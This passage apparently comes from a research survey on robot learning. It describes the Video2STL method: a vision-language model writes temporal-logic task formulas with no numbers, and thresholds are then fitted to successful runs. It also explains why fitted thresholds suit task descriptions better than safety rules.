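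Language models are particularly unreliable at choosing numbers, such as how many metres count as near. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, therefore divide the work. A vision-language model watches a video of a person or an animal doing the task and lists the events in it, using a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary lacks a word for something important, the model has to report the gap instead of inventing a predicate. It then writes formulas without any numbers, for example

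$$\mathcal{F}_{[0,H]}\big(\text{toward goal} \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[0,h_1]}(\text{at goal} \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[0,h_2]}\,\text{static})\big)$$

for pushing a cube to a target where it comes to rest. Software fits the thresholds and the time limits H, h₁ and h₂ to 70% of a set of successful robot runs, and discards formulas that don't agree with the other 30%.

Robots that learned from these formulas reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of runs over four tasks, and were still there at the end in 67.0%. With a hand-written reward, the rates were 81.5% and 59.5%. The gap of almost 19 points between the two rates for the formula-trained robots shows that brief successes are common here too, and reporting both rates is an easy way to reveal them.

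This way of fitting numbers suits a task description better than a safety rule. Discarding formulas that successful runs violate removes rules that are too strict, but it keeps formulas that every run satisfies. Dokhanchi and colleagues found such formulas among handwritten ones. Fitted time limits also record what robots have done, which may not be safe. If the successful runs include robots that stayed beside an obstacle for ten seconds, a recovery window fitted to them will allow ten seconds. *SafeVLA-Bench* prevents this by requiring every threshold to come from a standard, a hardware limit or another outside reference, and never from the policies under test. There are hardly any such references yet for the length of a recovery window.
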